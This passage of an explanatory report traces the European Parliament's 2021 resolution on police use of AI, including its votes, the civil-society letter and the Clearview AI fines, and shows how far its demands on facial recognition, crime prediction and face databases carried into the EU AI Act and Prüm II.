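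Civil society groups also sent a letter, organised by EDRi. It had 40 signatories according to Computer Weekly and 42 according to EDRi (2021). The signatories included Access Now, Fair Trials and a union of app-based drivers and couriers. They argued that the amendments would undermine the right to a fair trial and the presumption of innocence, and described the committee's text as the most balanced position available.

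In their letter, the members claimed that there was "not a single example of real-time biometric surveillance preventing a terrorist attack", but they cited no study. Their opponents had good reason to offer a counterexample in the debate, and none did. Keller's case concerned suspects whom investigators found after the attacks, and the de Vries case depended on a number plate. Johansson said that facial recognition systems "save lives" but gave no example of a live system stopping an attack.

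No one therefore refuted the claim, but this is weak evidence that live recognition cannot prevent attacks, because attacks are rare and police may not disclose how they stopped one. The claim also does not cover the other purposes the EPP and the Commission had in mind, such as finding a missing child or a wanted person.

The letter's figure of "false alarm rates of up to 99%" makes sense as the share of alerts that are wrong, rather than the share of passers-by whom the system wrongly flags. If the crowd in the earlier station example included one wanted person instead of ten, about 100 of 101 alerts would be false.

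### The votes

Members voted on Tuesday 5 October. They rejected the amendments first and voted on the whole text later that day, too late for Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* (2021) to report the result. HowTheyVote.eu, a website that tracks members' votes, also gives 5 October. The European Parliament's *Result of roll-call votes* (2021) for 6 October lists 58 votes, none of them on the Vitanov report. The resolution is nevertheless dated 6 October, probably because Parliament announced the result that day.

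The amendment to paragraph 31 failed by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic moment* (2021). The amendments on crime prediction and facial recognition failed too. Members voted on paragraph 6 in two parts and kept its reference to a legal requirement to prevent mass surveillance.

The EPP tried hardest to weaken the ban on mass surveillance, but 403 members rejected the amendment on mass surveillance, more than the 377 who voted for the resolution as a whole. At least 26 of the 403 must therefore have abstained, voted against the resolution or missed the final vote.

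Rogal reported that the EPP voted against the resolution with seven exceptions, while the Socialists, Renew Europe and the Greens supported it without exception. His article needs some caution because it gives the majority as 71 votes, when the margin was 129. Attendance the next day offers a rough check on his breakdown. The final vote on the Vitanov report had 687 participants, and the first roll call of 6 October had 688, including 174 from the EPP and 306 from the three supporting groups combined.

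Rogal's account fits these numbers. If all 306 voted in favour, the other 71 votes could have come from the Left, which had 39 members present, from members without a group and from a few dissenters on the right. If 167 EPP members voted against, they cast about two-thirds of the votes against. The other 81 would have been fewer than half as many as the 169 members who sat to the EPP's right or belonged to no group.

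The same attendance figures suggest that the amendment on mass surveillance divided the right. The three supporting groups and the Left had 345 members present, and 36 members had no group. Even if all of them had voted against the amendment, they would have supplied only 381 of the 403 votes against it, so around 20 members of the EPP or the groups to its right must have voted to keep the ban.

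## How much of it became law, and what happened where it did not?

The Commission sent Parliament its formal reply as document SP(2021)791 but left its proposal for the AI Act unchanged, without a moratorium on facial recognition. In December 2021, two months after the vote, it also proposed letting police forces search one another's facial images, which MEPs had urged it not to do without solid scientific evidence. Parliament could still pursue its demands by amending the AI Act, but any amendment needed the agreement of the member states' governments.

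### From the resolution to the AI Act

The Commission had proposed four bans. Slides published by the Council of the European Union list them as subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. None covered face databases or crime prediction.

Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who had both spoken in the 2021 debate, led Parliament's work on the Act. Petar Vitanov was the Socialists' shadow rapporteur in LIBE. In April 2022, Benifei and Tudorache proposed a ban on software that predicts who will offend.

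Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The EPP again asked for exceptions to the ban on live recognition, this time for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and catching people wanted under a European arrest warrant. Members kept the full ban by 335 votes to 235 (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). Benifei accused the EPP of going back on a compromise reached in committee. The 100-vote margin was smaller than in 2021, when the EPP's amendment on mass surveillance failed by 144 votes.

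Parliament had softened its position on recorded images. Tudorache pointed out that police could still search recordings after a serious crime if a judge authorised it. The 2021 moratorium would have suspended these searches.

The governments wanted more freedom for their police, and they reached a deal with Parliament in December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament gave up the full ban on live recognition. In return it kept several bans that the Commission had not proposed, though the one on crime prediction was much narrower than it had wanted. Members approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Its eight bans, twice as many as the Commission had proposed, have applied since 2 February 2025.

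| Use | 2021 resolution | Parliament's 2023 position | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private face databases | Ban on police use | Ban on AI that builds or expands face databases by untargeted scraping | Same as Parliament's position |
| Crime prediction | Opposes police predictions about individuals or groups, including those based on location | Ban on predictions from profiling, personality traits, location or past crimes, for individuals and groups | Ban only on predictions about an individual based solely on profiling or personality traits |
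| Social scoring | Supports a ban on mass-scale scoring | Ban for public authorities and companies | Ban for both, if the score leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context harm |
| Live facial recognition | Moratorium for police, and a ban on biometric mass surveillance | Ban in publicly accessible places, for everyone | Ban for police in publicly accessible places, with exceptions |
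| Retrospective facial recognition | Moratorium for police, except to identify victims | Ban on searching footage of public places, except for serious crimes with a judge's authorisation | Allowed as a high-risk use |

Social scoring is the demand that the Act meets most fully, and the ban goes further than the Commission's proposal by covering companies too.

### Face databases and Clearview AI

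Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act forbids anyone to sell or use AI that creates or expands a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV. This ban applies mainly to whoever builds the database, whereas Parliament's 2021 demand applied to the police as customers. The ban would not cover a company that licensed its photos or had users upload them, but under the resolution police still could not have used that company's database.

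It is less clear whether a detective who uploads a photo to Clearview AI breaks the law. The detective uses the search tool, while the company runs the software that collects the pictures. The search is illegal under the Act if a court treats the tool and the software as one AI system, but if it treats them as separate, police could argue that they never used the collection software.

Data protection authorities acted against Clearview without waiting for the Act. Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021) reported that privacy groups filed complaints against the company in several countries in May 2021. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order, and the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The penalties total almost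 €96 million.

They have not stopped Clearview, which has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it. Members of Parliament had complained of three billion pictures, and the title of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* puts the current figure at 60 billion faces. Vlačihová called the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing data protection and said the test was not going well. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, turned to criminal law and filed a complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

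A British case may settle how far the law reaches. The UK regulator fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no power to do so, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026. One question is whether a private company escapes the law because its customers are foreign police and security agencies, according to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The campaign group Privacy International argued that only the states themselves can claim such immunity. Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also denies monitoring people's behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business.

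The judges are interpreting both the EU regulation and the British version derived from it. Their ruling will not bind courts in the EU, but if Clearview wins, it could use the ruling to resist the European fines. The AI Act allows larger fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but authorities would have the same difficulty collecting them.

### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act forbids AI that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits and characteristics. The Act's recitals give examples such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime.

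The ban's main concession is the word "solely". Police cannot use software that rates a man as a likely burglar based only on his address, debts and car. If the developer adds reports that tie him to an earlier break-in, the rating no longer depends only on his profile, and the ban may not apply. The system would then be high-risk but legal. Chicago's old "heat list" would be a hard case because police could argue that arrest records are facts about crime, while critics could argue that they are part of a profile.

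The Act also dropped the reference to groups and to location. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, state that forecasts about places are in principle outside the ban because they do not assess a particular person. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Commission's reading is plausible, though, and under it the ban would not cover the maps of likely burglaries that police use most.

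The Act accepts Vitanov's objection to judging people by what others like them have done, but applies it only to the crudest systems. A developer can avoid the ban by adding a few facts about the individual, even if the system still relies mostly on the comparison with others.

The bans on crime prediction and live recognition by police also do not apply uniformly across the EU. They rest partly on the EU's powers over data protection, as *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains. Denmark has an opt-out from police rules adopted under those powers, and Ireland has a more limited one.

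### Live facial recognition

Police may use live recognition in publicly accessible places for three purposes under Article 5(1)(h):

- finding missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

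A country must first pass a law that allows this, and it may set stricter limits or refuse altogether. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in urgent cases they can start at once and request it within 24 hours. For each use, they must limit the time, the place and whom they look for.

Under the Act, police could use the camera van outside the stadium to look for a kidnapped child or a murder suspect, but not for pickpockets. The Act has no equivalent of the moratorium's fourth condition, empirical evidence that the technology is necessary. A judge decides whether a particular use is necessary, but nobody has to show that live recognition works in general.

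The result is close to the EPP's failed 2021 amendment on mass surveillance. The Act contains all of that amendment's conditions, along with a list of purposes much like the one the Commission originally proposed.

The German state of Hesse has used the exceptions roughly as lawmakers intended. In July 2025 its police began using live facial recognition in the district around Frankfurt's main station to look for missing people, trafficking victims and suspected terrorists.

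In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it an offence to take part in assemblies banned under a child protection law, and let police use facial recognition to identify people who commit petty offences. The changes were aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Using live facial recognition for this purpose would clearly violate the AI Act. But police can photograph a march and run the pictures through facial recognition later, and the Commission's guidelines treat identification as retrospective once the person is likely to have left the scene. The Act's restrictions on retrospective searches did not yet apply.

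Human rights law restricts police use of facial recognition. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and free expression by using facial recognition to identify and arrest him. The ruling supports Vitanov's warning about demonstrations, but a protester who wants to rely on it may have to spend years in court.

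### Recorded images and Prüm II

Under the Act, police can search recorded images for a known suspect if a judge or an administrative authority approves within 48 hours. They need no approval to first identify a possible suspect from facts linked to the crime, so a detective with one photo from a robbery can search without asking a judge, despite the risk of lookalikes. Two trained people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but national law can exempt the police from this requirement.

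In 2021, Parliament wanted to permanently ban recognising people by gait or voice. The Act has no separate ban on this, but its rules on remote biometric identification cover gait and voice as well as faces, with the same exceptions for all three.

The Commission's December 2021 proposal on sharing police data became the Prüm II regulation in 2024. The regulation added facial images to the data that police already exchange across borders. An officer's search goes through a central router to the other countries' databases, and a trained person must confirm any match before the other country sends the name and other details. These searches are limited to offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least a year, a much lower threshold than the one for live recognition.

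Parliament approved Prüm II as co-legislator. This was its clearest retreat from the 2021 resolution, in which it had asked for solid evidence first.

### Assessments, registers and the delay

The Act requires police to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and to register their use of it. Both duties resemble demands in the resolution, but they offer the public much less. Police carry out the assessment themselves and send the results to a supervisory authority. They register their use in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain authorities can see, so a journalist cannot use it to find out which software a police force runs.

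Benifei's objection to self-assessment also still applies in part, because developers of crime prediction software can certify their own products, although biometric systems may need an outside check.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies in full yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes police AI, officially because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

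Developers and public users of systems already on the market before the new date have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. The grace period covers later copies of the same model, so a police force could buy facial recognition software in 2028 and use it for two years without meeting the new requirements.

The same amendment lets police process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check high-risk systems for bias. These checks could help police find the unequal error rates that worried MEPs in 2021, but the amendment does not require them.

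In May 2026 the European Commission published its first review of the bans. Most governments represented at the relevant meeting saw no need for changes, according to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission also examined 3,791 reported AI incidents. Those in the biometric category often involved cameras that identified suspects by their faces. The Commission considered such uses already covered by the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply. The only possible gap it identified was AI that produces sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. New bans on such AI took effect on 2 December 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

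The review also addressed emotion recognition, a technology behind iBorderCtrl, the lie-detection project that members had criticised. The Act bans it at work and in education but not at borders. Several respondents asked for a ban in migration, and the Commission replied that it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules would be insufficient. It is hard to see how such evidence could exist before the rules apply.

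### Did the report influence the Act?

The best evidence of the resolution's influence is the overlap in people and wording. Tudorache wrote the 2021 demand on private face databases and then helped lead the work on the Act, which bans the scraping that such databases depend on. The Commission had not proposed this ban. Parliament's 2023 position on crime prediction covered groups and location, as the resolution had. When the rapporteurs drafted a ban on live recognition, they already knew from the 2021 vote that a majority would resist the EPP on the issue.

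But others were asking for much the same. In their joint opinion of June 2021, the data protection authorities called for bans on individual crime prediction, biometric recognition in public and all social scoring. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaign groups, had been collecting signatures for a ban on biometric mass surveillance since February 2021. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic study of the bans, credits data protection bodies and groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the negotiations.

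The Commission knew of the report while it was still a draft, and listed Parliament's work on AI in criminal matters in the memorandum to its April 2021 proposal. It proposed exceptions allowing live recognition anyway.

Benifei and Tudorache might well have written similar amendments without the resolution, since they already held these views and could draw on the regulators' opinion. The report probably mattered more for showing that a majority in Parliament supported such measures. Its influence is much easier to see in Parliament's 2023 position than in the final rules on facial recognition, which also needed the governments' agreement.
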